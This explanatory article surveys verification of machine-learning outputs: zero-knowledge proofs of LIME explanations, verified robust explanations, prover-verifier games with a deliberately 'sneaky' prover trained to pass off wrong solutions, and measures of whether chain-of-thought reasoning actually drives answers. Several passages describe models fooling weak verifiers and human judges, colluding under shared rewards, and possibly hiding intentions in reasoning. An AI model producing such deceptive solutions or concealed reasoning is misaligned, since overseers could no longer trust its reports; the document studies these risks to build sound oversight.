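ExpProof combines two cryptographic tools. The first, a commitment, works like a sealed envelope. The bank feeds a message $m$ and a random number $\rho$ into a public function and publishes the result, $\text{Commit}(m;\rho)$. Nobody can work out the message from the result, and the bank cannot feasibly find a different message that gives the same result. Without the random number, anyone could find out whether the message was "yes" or "no" by computing the commitment to each and checking which one the bank had published.

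*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurer that passes an audit with one model and could then switch to another. If the insurer has published a commitment to the audited model, it can prove to each customer that this model made the decision, without revealing the model.

ExpProof uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that an explanation was computed as promised. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In an example from *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), a citizen proves that they qualify for a benefit without disclosing their income.

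Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed how this is possible, using the problem of colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbours match. A prover who knows such a colouring can demonstrate it as follows:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that all the red nodes might become blue, and sends a commitment to the colour of each node.
2. The verifier picks two neighbouring nodes at random.
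3. The prover opens those two commitments, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

The prover reshuffles the colours before every round, so the verifier sees only two different random colours each round, which it could have made up itself. If no valid colouring exists, at least one pair of neighbours must match. In a network with 100 neighbouring pairs, each round has at least a 1% chance of catching a cheating prover. The chance that it goes undetected for 1,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 23,000. The method extends to every problem in NP, because a computer can translate any of them into a colouring problem.

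Modern systems don't need this back-and-forth. They turn a computation into a long list of additions and multiplications and encode all the intermediate values in a polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so checking a few points chosen at random from an enormous set exposes almost any false claim. This makes the proof short and quick to check, however long the original computation was.

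### What the bank commits to and what it proves

Before it takes any applications, the bank publishes commitments to its model's weights and to a secret random number $r_p$. The model's architecture is public. The settings for LIME can be public too, or the bank can commit to them. Each application then runs as follows:

1. The applicant sends their data $x$ and a random number $r_v$.
2. The bank computes its decision and uses $r_p+r_v$ to generate altered copies of $x$ (300 in the main experiments).
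3. The bank runs the model on every copy, fits LIME's linear model to the results, and picks the features with the largest coefficients as the explanation (five in the experiments).
4. The bank sends the decision, the explanation and a proof that it carried out all these computations correctly with the committed weights.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof against $x$, $r_v$, the decision, the explanation and the published commitments.

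The two random numbers stop the bank from choosing convenient copies. If it could generate the copies alone, it could try 100 sets and use the one that made sex or race look least important. It has to commit to $r_p$ before it sees $r_v$, so it can't control the sum.

Fitting the linear model is the hardest step to prove. The bank must find the coefficients $w$ with the lowest loss $\ell(w)$, which is LIME's weighted squared error plus a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. Repeating the search inside a zero-knowledge proof would be slow, so the bank searches outside the proof and proves only that its solution $\hat w$ is close to the best one.

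It does so with a companion function $g$, known as the dual, whose value can never exceed the lowest possible loss. For any permitted input $\hat v$ to this function,

$$\ell(\hat w)-\min_w \ell(w)\;\le\;\ell(\hat w)-g(\hat v).$$

If the bank's solution has a loss of 0.503 and the dual has a value of 0.501, the best possible loss lies between them, so the bank's loss is at most 0.002 above it. The proof shows that this gap is below a fixed tolerance. The tolerance must be small, or the bank could choose between solutions that rank the features differently.

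Other steps needed similar shortcuts. Zero-knowledge software can't easily handle exponentials, which LIME uses to weight the copies, so the bank proves that it took each value from a precomputed table. The software also works only with whole numbers. Rounding the neural networks' weights to four decimal places lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Simpler versions of LIME and a search for the boundary

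Yadav and colleagues tested four versions of LIME to find out which takes the least computation to prove. Each version sampled altered copies of the input from either a uniform or a Gaussian distribution, and either gave more weight to copies closer to the input or weighted them all equally.

All four versions have trouble with applicants who are far from the model's decision boundary. If the bank would reject every altered copy, the copies don't show what would have led to acceptance. Another version, BorderLIME, first moves away from the applicant in small steps in several random directions until the decision changes. It then runs LIME around the nearest point where this happened. The step size is meant to be the model's stability radius, a distance within which no applicant's decision changes. In the experiments, Yadav and colleagues estimated a suitable step size by trial and error.

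### Proof times, sizes and fidelity

The experiments used three standard datasets: Adult (14 features), Credit (23) and German Credit (20). The models were neural networks with two layers of 16 hidden units and random forests with five or six trees. The table gives averages over 50 inputs, measured on a server with 64 processors. The copies of each input were sampled with Gaussian noise and weighted equally.

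| Model and method | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

The applicant has almost no work to do. Producing 10,000 explanations of the kind that needs the least computation would take the bank's server about eight days, although the researchers made no special effort to run the computations in parallel. These networks are also tiny, with fewer than 1,000 weights.

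To measure fidelity, Yadav and colleagues drew 1,000 random points near each input and counted how often the explanation's linear model and the original model predicted the same class. Their charts show little difference between the four versions of LIME, though Gaussian copies did slightly better on Credit, which has the most features. BorderLIME was at least as faithful as ordinary LIME and sometimes more so. Using 5,000 copies instead of 300 improved fidelity in every case. Yadav and colleagues recommend Gaussian copies of equal weight as the best compromise between computation and fidelity.

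### A model built to fool LIME still passes

ExpProof's soundness holds against any bank with realistic computing power. This is much stronger than the soundness of a Merlin-Arthur classifier, which researchers measure against one particular adversary. But ExpProof proves only the much narrower claim that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model. It does not guarantee that LIME's output describes the model accurately.

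ExpProof prevents some deceptions. The bank can't use one model for decisions and another for explanations, because both have to match the same commitment. It also can't change LIME's settings for a difficult applicant.

A bank can still pass ExpProof's check with a single model that treats real applicants differently from LIME's artificial copies. The bank runs this model on the copies, fits the linear model correctly and proves that it did so, but the explanation leaves out the feature that decided the case. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot prevent an owner from training a model to produce biased decisions and innocuous explanations.

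The public architecture might reveal a crude version that has a separate component for spotting artificial inputs. But an ordinary network can also learn to hide a feature, as the manipulated census networks did, and then the evidence would be in the secret weights. The fidelity test might not help, because its 1,000 points are also artificial.

The bank also keeps some of the freedom that Bordt and colleagues describe, because it can try many models and settings in advance and commit to the combination with the most flattering explanations. Changing the explanation method may not solve the problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that, for any explanation method that meets some natural conditions, there are datasets and models for which the method cannot be used to distinguish a fair model from an unfair one.

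Yadav and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof of training, which could show that the bank did not add a reward for flattering explanations to the training objective. *ZKBoost* (2026), for example, develops such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. *ZK-Value* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to a different kind of explanation, proving that scores for the value of individual training examples were computed correctly from committed data.

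Proofs about a model's behaviour also have limits. Luck and colleagues found that a model can pass a cryptographic audit on a fixed dataset and still behave very differently after deployment.

The commitment remains useful for the direct tests that Bordt and colleagues recommend. An auditor could compare how the model treats men and women, or attack it with an adversarial prover if it is a Merlin-Arthur classifier. Proofs tied to the same commitment would show applicants that the model the auditor tested was also used to decide their cases.

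### Verifying a claim about the model itself

Formal verification can establish something that ExpProof leaves open. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compute robust explanations. These are sets of features that guarantee the model's output as long as they stay fixed and every other feature changes only a little. Formally, a set $E$ is a robust explanation of the output on $x$ if

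$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{whenever}\quad x'_j=x_j \text{ for } j\in E \ \text{ and }\ |x'_j-x_j|\le\epsilon \text{ for } j\notin E.$$

This guarantee covers every point in the region, whereas LIME samples a few hundred. The verifier is a program that follows ranges of values through the network instead of single inputs. For example, if a unit computes $2a-b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the output ranges show that the predicted class always scores highest, the program has proved the claim.

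The ranges are often too wide to settle the question. The program then splits the problem into two cases, according to whether a particular unit is active, and tries again. After 30 rounds of splitting there could be a billion cases, so the program has to stop at a time limit.

The method builds an explanation by going through the features one at a time, letting each vary along with those it has already found unnecessary. If the program proves that the output can't change, the feature is unnecessary. If it finds a counterexample, the feature belongs in the explanation. Earlier methods also held a feature fixed whenever the program ran out of time. De Palma and colleagues label such features "unknown" and let them keep varying, which makes it easier to find counterexamples for the remaining features.

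This made a large difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the largest network, the older definition took about seven hours per image and produced no counterexamples. The new one took under two hours and, on average, found counterexamples for 467 of the 733 features in the explanation, with the other 266 unknown. The table shows how the time grows with the size of the network, using the older definition for the smallest network and the new one for the other two.

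| Units in the network | Parameters | Allowed change $\epsilon$ | Features in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 157,000 | 2/255 | 204 | 14 seconds |
| 24,600 | 218,000 | 8/255 | 462 | 19 minutes |
| 230,000 | 17.2 million | 16/255 | 733 | 109 minutes |

The last two rows are averages over only ten and three images, respectively, and developers had trained those two networks specifically to be easier to verify. All the networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. De Palma and colleagues say that extending the method to other architectures will require further advances in verification. The method could easily handle the bank networks in the ExpProof experiments, which have 32 ReLU units.

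The program needs the network's weights, so an applicant who sees only decisions cannot run it. The bank would have to run it or give an auditor access.

Even a correct robust explanation can mislead if the allowed change, $\epsilon$, is too small. Suppose a network's input codes men as 0 and women as 1, and its decision flips at 0.5. If $\epsilon$ is 0.25, the sex field never reaches 0.5, so the explanation can leave it out, even though changing the applicant's sex would reverse the decision. An auditor would have to let the field take both values.

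Robust explanations aren't unique either. On a set of traffic signs, going through the features in one order gave explanations that averaged 352 features, and another order gave an average of 737. A bank could therefore still choose among several true explanations.

A bank might be able to prove such a claim without revealing its model's weights. Yadav and colleagues point out that the owner of a neural network can prove the network's stability radius in zero knowledge. This proof would establish a property of the model itself, and the bank would need to produce it only once.

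## Written solutions that a weaker model can check

Software can check an ExpProof certificate because every step in it is arithmetic. Solutions that language models write in ordinary English rarely come with such a checker, and their readers may be far less capable than the model. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI made the first large-scale attempt to use a prover-verifier game on such solutions. Their prover, a GPT-4-family model, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The verifier, a much smaller model from the same family, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers wanted to know whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check, a property they call legibility.

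### Right answers in unreadable solutions

Kirchner and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train the prover for correctness alone. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. Here, a program compared each final answer with the known one and gave a reward only if they matched. Accuracy rose, but the solutions became longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

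The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. The judges were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that the judges made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

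### A helpful and a sneaky prover

In the game, a single language model plays two provers, and the prompt sets its role. The helpful prover tries to write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to get a wrong one accepted. The verifier reads the problem and the solution, and outputs a score $v$ between 0 and 1 for how likely the solution is to be correct.

Kirchner and colleagues adapt the two standard conditions as follows:

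- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier gives each of its solutions a score of 1.
- **Soundness:** the verifier gives a score of 0 to every wrong solution that any prover of the same model family could write.

Completeness therefore includes the prover's own accuracy. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, so neither condition rules out faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

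The prover's reward $r(v,q)$ depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution fits the prover's role. If the helpful prover is right or the sneaky prover is wrong, $q=1$. Otherwise $q=0$. The theory requires two things of the reward:

$$r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,0)\ \text{ for all } v_1,v_2,\qquad r(v_1,1)>r(v_2,1)\ \text{ whenever } v_1>v_2.$$

The first condition gives any solution that fits the prover's role a higher reward than any that does not, so the helpful prover cannot gain by replacing a clumsy correct solution with a convincing wrong one. The second rewards solutions that fit the role more highly the more convincing they are, so the sneaky prover gains by finding wrong solutions that convince the verifier. For example, the reward $q(1+v)$ meets both conditions because it is 0 for solutions that do not fit the role and rises with $v$ from 1 to 2 for those that do.

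With such rewards, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound outcomes, as in Anil and colleagues' result for a verifier that commits first. Hammond and Adam-Day's objection to the original theorem also applies here, because this version still requires zero error.

The theorem also holds when the verifier is strong. A verifier that could solve every problem by itself would be complete and sound even if the prover sent only a final answer, because it could compare that answer with its own. Only the verifier's limitations, then, can push the prover to write a legible solution.

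### Training in rounds

The training problems came from GSM, a standard set of grade-school problems, and from 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. Half of them went to the prover and half to the verifier. Each round has three steps:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier trains on solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. It compares solutions to the same problem and learns to give the right one a higher score.
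2. A fresh copy of the prover trains against this verifier, with a randomly chosen role for each problem.
3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

A trick that fooled the verifier in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next.

The reward that worked best in practice violates the first condition. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtract the batch's average score from each score to get $V'$. An above-average solution gets a reward of $V'$ if it fits the role and $-V'$ if it does not. Every other solution gets −1. Suppose the helpful prover writes a wrong solution with $V'=0.6$ and a right one with $V'=-0.2$. The wrong solution gets −0.6 and the right one gets −1, so the prover receives a higher reward for the wrong solution because it is more convincing.

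Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because one that put correctness first gave worse results. Under that alternative, the two provers soon wrote so differently that a very small classifier could identify which had written a solution. Since the helpful prover is usually right and the sneaky one usually wrong, a verifier can then judge solutions by their style rather than by the mathematics. Anil and colleagues looked for this kind of "tell" in their frozen verifiers. With the chosen reward, the small classifier could still separate the provers almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round.

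### How weak the verifier should be

The researchers tried verifiers of several sizes, measured by the computing power used in their initial training on text.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, with weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improves, and the verifier becomes harder to fool |
| Equal | Accurate provers with poor legibility, and a verifier that becomes no harder to fool |

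With the smallest verifier, the prover answered a question about a father's age by concluding that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a verifier is too weak to check anything. When the verifier is as large as the prover, a sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes because the two models are alike. But the researchers tuned the training for only one verifier size, 1/1,000, so poor settings may explain some of the failures.

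To test soundness, the researchers trained new provers solely to attack the verifiers from each of five rounds. The attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was 1/100 the size of the prover, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers from after the first round. When it was 1/1,000 the size, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fifth round. As with Morgana, these tests cover only the attacks that the researchers tried.

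The sneaky solutions that still fooled the verifier became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from an early round correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then calculated 5 × 9 as 36. Two rounds later, a sneaky solution gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The arithmetic in this second solution is right, but it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3.

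### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements without calculators or notes. They saw right and wrong solutions from the original prover, the prover trained for correctness alone, and the helpful provers of each round. They judged solutions from later rounds more accurately and more quickly. By the last round, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original prover's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

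The wrong solutions in this test were all the helpful prover's own mistakes. The only human evidence on a sneaky prover's solutions comes from an earlier pilot with 10 people and a one-minute limit. These judges became less accurate from round to round, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

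The pilot's result, if correct, is also a reason for concern, because training made the verifier harder to fool while the sneaky prover became better at fooling people. Kirchner and colleagues say that a solution is legible to people only if similar-looking wrong solutions do not deceive them. The main test shows that people can check an honest prover's work, but not that they could catch a dishonest one.

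### The legibility tax

The prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained for correctness alone. OpenAI says the game improved the prover half as much as training for correctness did, which implies that the original prover solved roughly 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the loss of 20 percentage points a legibility tax. The term builds on the "performance tax" that Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, defined in his 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* as the performance a model loses through alignment. Such taxes matter because companies in a competitive market may avoid safety methods that make their products worse.

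Some of this loss may come from the experiment's setup. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the same network was also learning to give wrong answers. The prover also had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that one model could reason however works best and a second could turn the result into a legible solution. They acknowledge that the loss might then shrink or disappear.

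### A translator for a fixed solver

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee put this suggestion into practice. Their game has four parts:

- The **solver** trains only for right answers and does not change during the game.
- The **translator** receives the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it.
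- The **sneaky translator** also receives the right answer, and writes a convincing solution that ends in a different one.
- The **verifier** judges whether a solution's final answer is right.

Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" if the rewritten solution has the same final answer as the original. This is much weaker than the usual meaning of the word. "Answer-preserving" is a better name, because the translator may change all the reasoning.

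They also remove accuracy from the definition of completeness. The verifier must fully accept the translator's solution whenever the answer is correct, but the translator doesn't have to solve every problem correctly, because a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable solutions to others.

Their theorem again assumes that the verifier commits first. In every equilibrium, the translator preserves the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound. Conversely, any translator and verifier with these properties form an equilibrium with a suitable sneaky translator. The argument for completeness and soundness is similar to that for the earlier games. The translator keeps the solver's answer because it always earns less by changing it.

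### When the solver is wrong

In the theorem, the translator earns its reward by keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer is right. So when the solver makes a mistake, both translators try to deceive the verifier. This does no harm in equilibrium, where the verifier rejects every wrong answer, but during training it would teach the translator to write persuasive arguments for the solver's wrong answers.

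Kim and Lee therefore use a different reward in training. For each problem, the translator writes four versions, and the researchers rescale the verifier's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version receives −2 if it changes the solver's answer or scores below average. An above-average version that keeps the answer receives its rescaled score if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong. The table gives an example in which all four versions keep the solver's answer.

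| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver was wrong, the translator earns the most for a version that is only slightly more convincing than average. With four versions, a rescaled score can't reach 2, so every above-average version still earns more than every below-average one. The change of sign removes the incentive to be as persuasive as possible. But a good verifier would give a low score to a version that makes the solver's mistake easy to see, so that version would earn −2.

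### Accuracy with and without the translator

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and both translators, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They trained for eight rounds and tested on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Translator's rewritten solutions | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

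The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. This was easy to achieve because the translator's prompt includes the solver's answer and an instruction to end with it.

Here the ordinary game achieved only 27% of the improvement that came from training for correctness, compared with about half in OpenAI's original experiment. Kim and Lee used different models, a different learning algorithm and a different verifier loss, and they gave the sneaky prover the right answer. They also stopped the ordinary game at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores.

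They also point to another possible cause. The prover in the ordinary game had to write its legible solution with no chain of thought (private working before the final text), whereas the translator starts from a finished solution. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover reason first and would judge the legibility of only the final text. Until somebody runs that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 35-point gap comes from combining the two goals in one model.

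### A shorter solution with a missing step

Kim and Lee observe that the rewritten solutions generally became shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people find them easier to check. They report little improvement in legibility in a trial with a smaller verifier.

One of the paper's examples suggests that shorter solutions can be worse. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. In the last round, the translator stated the 42, calculated the 126, and wrote "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translator took the same two steps but gave the wrong total, "Answer: 126 books".

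These two texts are nearly identical except for the last line. To accept the first and reject the second, the verifier has to work out that the two numbers should be added, which is the step it most needed to see. The prompt instructed the translator to avoid logical leaps and use the solver's exact reasoning, but the reward depended only on the final answer and the verifier's score. A verifier with about a fifth as many parameters as the solver can probably add two numbers without help, so the reward did little to encourage the translator to show the sum.

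### Justifying an answer or reporting how the model found it

Even a rewritten solution with no gaps may not show how the solver reached its answer. The translator could write the same derivation, with 126 books today and 42 yesterday, whether the solver had calculated 42 × 4 = 168 or remembered the answer from its training data. The verifier would be right to accept it either way. The derivation justifies the answer, which is enough for a reader who wants to know how many books the library lent, but not for one who wants to know whether the solver can handle the next problem.

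Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish explainability, which means describing the model's reasoning, right or wrong, from legibility, which lets a reader check a solution without knowing how the model found it. They argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

Kim and Lee's decoupled game has one advantage for people who want to understand the solver. The solver's reasoning does not have to convince the verifier, so a monitor can still read it in its original form. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's chain of thought to look good could encourage the model to hide its intentions. However, the solver was trained only to give right answers, so nothing in that training requires its written reasoning to be readable or to reflect how it reached them.

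Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure these two properties separately. To find out whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after $k$ tokens (words or parts of words) and make the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and $T$ is the full length of the reasoning, the causal importance of the reasoning is

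$$\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 bit when they are as different as possible. If the model assigns its answer a 95% probability before it writes anything and that probability never changes, the causal importance is 0. If the probability is 5% for the first nine tenths of the text and 95% after that, the causal importance is about 0.64 bits.

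The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is enough to reach an answer without the question. The researchers remove the final answer from the text and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained on 40 kinds of mathematical and logical tasks with a reward only for right answers, the causal importance of its written reasoning fell on 19 of the tasks and the reasoning's sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning was about 5 percentage points more accurate. The written reasoning on those tasks evidently did not produce the answers.

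This test detects any dependence of the answer on the text, so causal importance would also be high if the answer depended on a private code, like the punctuation marks in the rationale games. For Kim and Lee's translator, the result is clear without an experiment, because the solver chooses its answer before the translator starts and the rewritten text cannot have influenced it.

### Whether legible reasoning has to cost accuracy

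Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found no legibility tax when they added a reward for either causal importance or sufficiency. Each reward generally raised both measures, and accuracy stayed about the same as when they rewarded only right answers. A model could score well on sufficiency by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained under a stricter version of the measure that removes any restatement of the question.

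Good examples helped even more. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers first trained the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model. With 64 examples, sufficiency reached about 0.65 after further training, compared with less than 0.1 without examples. With the larger sets of examples, accuracy ended at roughly 50% to 63%, compared with about 30%. However, these experiments do not show that a weak verifier could catch a false solution, because GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger reader than the verifiers in the two games and the sufficiency test does not require its answers to be right.

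Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, did use weak readers. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models and had two small models try to finish each problem from increasingly long portions of the reasoning. Reasoning ranks high in usefulness if the small models often get the right answer from it, even from the early portions. The researchers also had small models look for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The last column of the table gives the small models' F1 score on naturally occurring mistakes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

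| Model that wrote the reasoning | Accuracy | Rank in usefulness (of 12) | F1 score for finding its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 0.63 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 0.85 |

Across all 12 models, accuracy and usefulness had a moderate negative correlation of −0.39. This is weak evidence for a legibility tax, because the models differ in many other ways. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models, yet they ranked first and third in usefulness.

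Longer reasoning tended to be more useful (correlation 0.68). This casts doubt on brevity as a sign of legibility, although the solutions in OpenAI's first experiment became both longer and harder to read. Roytburg and colleagues found no reliable link between usefulness and error detection on graduate-level science questions, where a small model may not know the facts it must check. They did not test human readers either.

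### Sharing a reward or a judge

Several newer systems train a solver and a checker together without a sneaky prover. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a risk of rewarding one model for both jobs. If the model practises checking on pairs of wrong solutions, it may start to write empty or obviously wrong ones because these are easy to reject. This form of collusion produces correct verdicts on worthless solutions. The provers in OpenAI's game have no such incentive, since they earn nothing when the verifier correctly rejects their work.

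In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) split the work between a searcher, which collects documents, and a generator, which answers from them or declines to answer. The searcher earns a reward only if the documents contain enough evidence and the generator answers. The generator earns a reward for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient and for declining when it is not.

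The generator can learn to decline too often, as Arthur can with "don't know". To counter this, Park and colleagues add irrelevant documents to sufficient evidence, so the generator learns to answer from imperfect material. On seven sets of questions, the system averaged 42.3% with one base model, compared with 40.3% for the best competing system. But the searcher and generator cooperate throughout training, so these scores do not measure how well the generator would perform if the searcher tried to mislead it.

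The games of Kirchner and colleagues and of Kim and Lee also need problems with known final answers, but many mathematical proofs have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system in which a trained verifier reads whole proofs and rewards the model that wrote them. When the model wrote a proof and assessed it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. The developers therefore trained the model to write each proof and then critique it, using the verifier's format and grading rules.

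## Verifiers that question the prover over several rounds

The verifiers of written solutions read a text once and then decide. If the text leaves out the step that matters, as the translator's solution about the library books did, the verifier must guess the step or work it out itself. A verifier that can ask questions could ask for the missing step. It can also choose its questions at random after the prover has made its claim, so the prover can't prepare for them. The proof of graph non-isomorphism relies on such random questions.

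Questions help only if the verifier can check the answers. Suppose it asks whether a program handles an empty list. "Yes" is weak evidence from a prover whose goal is to get the program accepted. A line-by-line account of what the program does with an empty list is more useful because the verifier can follow it. Each question also adds a risk that the verifier will reject a true claim, because an honest prover may answer badly or the verifier may misread a good answer.

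### Channels, turns and losses

Hammond and Adam-Day describe such games in a common framework they call messaging games. The designer specifies the players and their losses, the channels that carry their messages, and who may speak in each channel at each step. Players see only the messages in their own channels, and the game ends when the verifier accepts or rejects.

The table compares the main games. The last column shows which problems each can settle in theory, when the provers have unlimited computing power and the verifier has little.

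| Game | Provers | What the verifier receives | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | One helpful, one hostile | One message from either prover | MA |
| Debate | Two with opposite answers | The whole exchange | PSPACE |
| Questions to one prover | One | Answers to its questions | PSPACE |
| Questions to two provers | Two with the same aim | Separate answers from each | NEXP |

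MA is like NP, except that the verifier may toss coins and occasionally err. Shamir showed that interactive proofs can verify exactly the problems in PSPACE. NEXP includes problems whose certificates may be exponentially long. Two provers add power because the verifier can ask both about the same detail and compare their answers. The provers may agree on a story beforehand, but they can't communicate during the questioning.

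Hammond and Adam-Day also define zero-knowledge versions with two extra verifiers. One tries to learn more than the verdict from the prover, and the other tries to imitate their conversation without the prover's help. The game penalizes the prover if the imitation is poor, because the conversation must have revealed something beyond the verdict. A company could use such a game to stop customers from copying its model by questioning it.

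Their game with one questioned prover penalises worst cases instead of averages. Let $e_1$ be the highest probability of a wrong verdict on any true case, and $e_0$ the highest on any false case. The losses are

$$L_V=e_1+e_0,\qquad L_P=e_1-e_0.$$

A protocol is valid if $e_1+e_0$ is below 1, where $e_1$ is the verifier's error on true cases with the protocol's own prover and $e_0$ is its error on false cases with the prover that misleads it most. In the earlier example with three checks, the valid protocol has a loss of 0.5. The protocol that minimised the average loss errs half the time on both the rare true case and the false one, so its loss is now 1. The verifier therefore prefers the valid protocol.

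Nobody can measure the worst-case loss over all inputs from a finite sample. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that minimising the average loss comes close enough to minimising the worst-case loss if the problem is sufficiently regular. Alternatively, the designer can add an adversary that searches for the hardest inputs.

### Matching graphs and buggy programs

Hammond and Adam-Day first tested the games on 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 vertices. The verifier was a network too small to recognise all the isomorphic pairs by itself, and the prover was a larger network. When the verifier could question one prover, it learned to recognise isomorphic pairs almost perfectly. The one-message game, debate and the game in which the verifier questioned two provers brought no improvement.

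The task suits questioning particularly well because the verifier can pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for the matching vertex in the other. If the prover keeps finding similar vertices, the graphs are probably isomorphic. The verifier cannot ask questions in the one-message game, and the method is harder to learn with two provers. The experiment therefore shows that networks can learn a useful line of questioning, but it is weak evidence about which game is best in general.

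The second task was to decide whether a Python program meets a specification written in English. For each of 4,877 programming problems, the researchers took two correct human solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. The median change was seven characters. GPT-4o served as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Over eight rounds, both models trained on the conversations in which they had earned a reward. In the question games, the provers argued for accepting the program whether or not it was correct.

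Every game made the verifier somewhat more accurate than one trained to judge programs on its own. The two games in which the verifier asks questions helped most, with gains of around 11%. The researchers also ran each trained verifier ten times on every test program and counted the programs it misjudged every time. The verifier trained in the game with two questioned provers had the fewest.

Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. The verifier working alone tended to reject too many programs. Training made this worse because it used only conversations that ended in the right verdict, and few of those were acceptances. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones during training, the verifier working alone became much more accurate, while the games' average accuracy changed little.

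The same change helped debate avoid persistent errors. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that debate favours rejection in this task because one debater has to point to only one bug, while the other has to defend every line.

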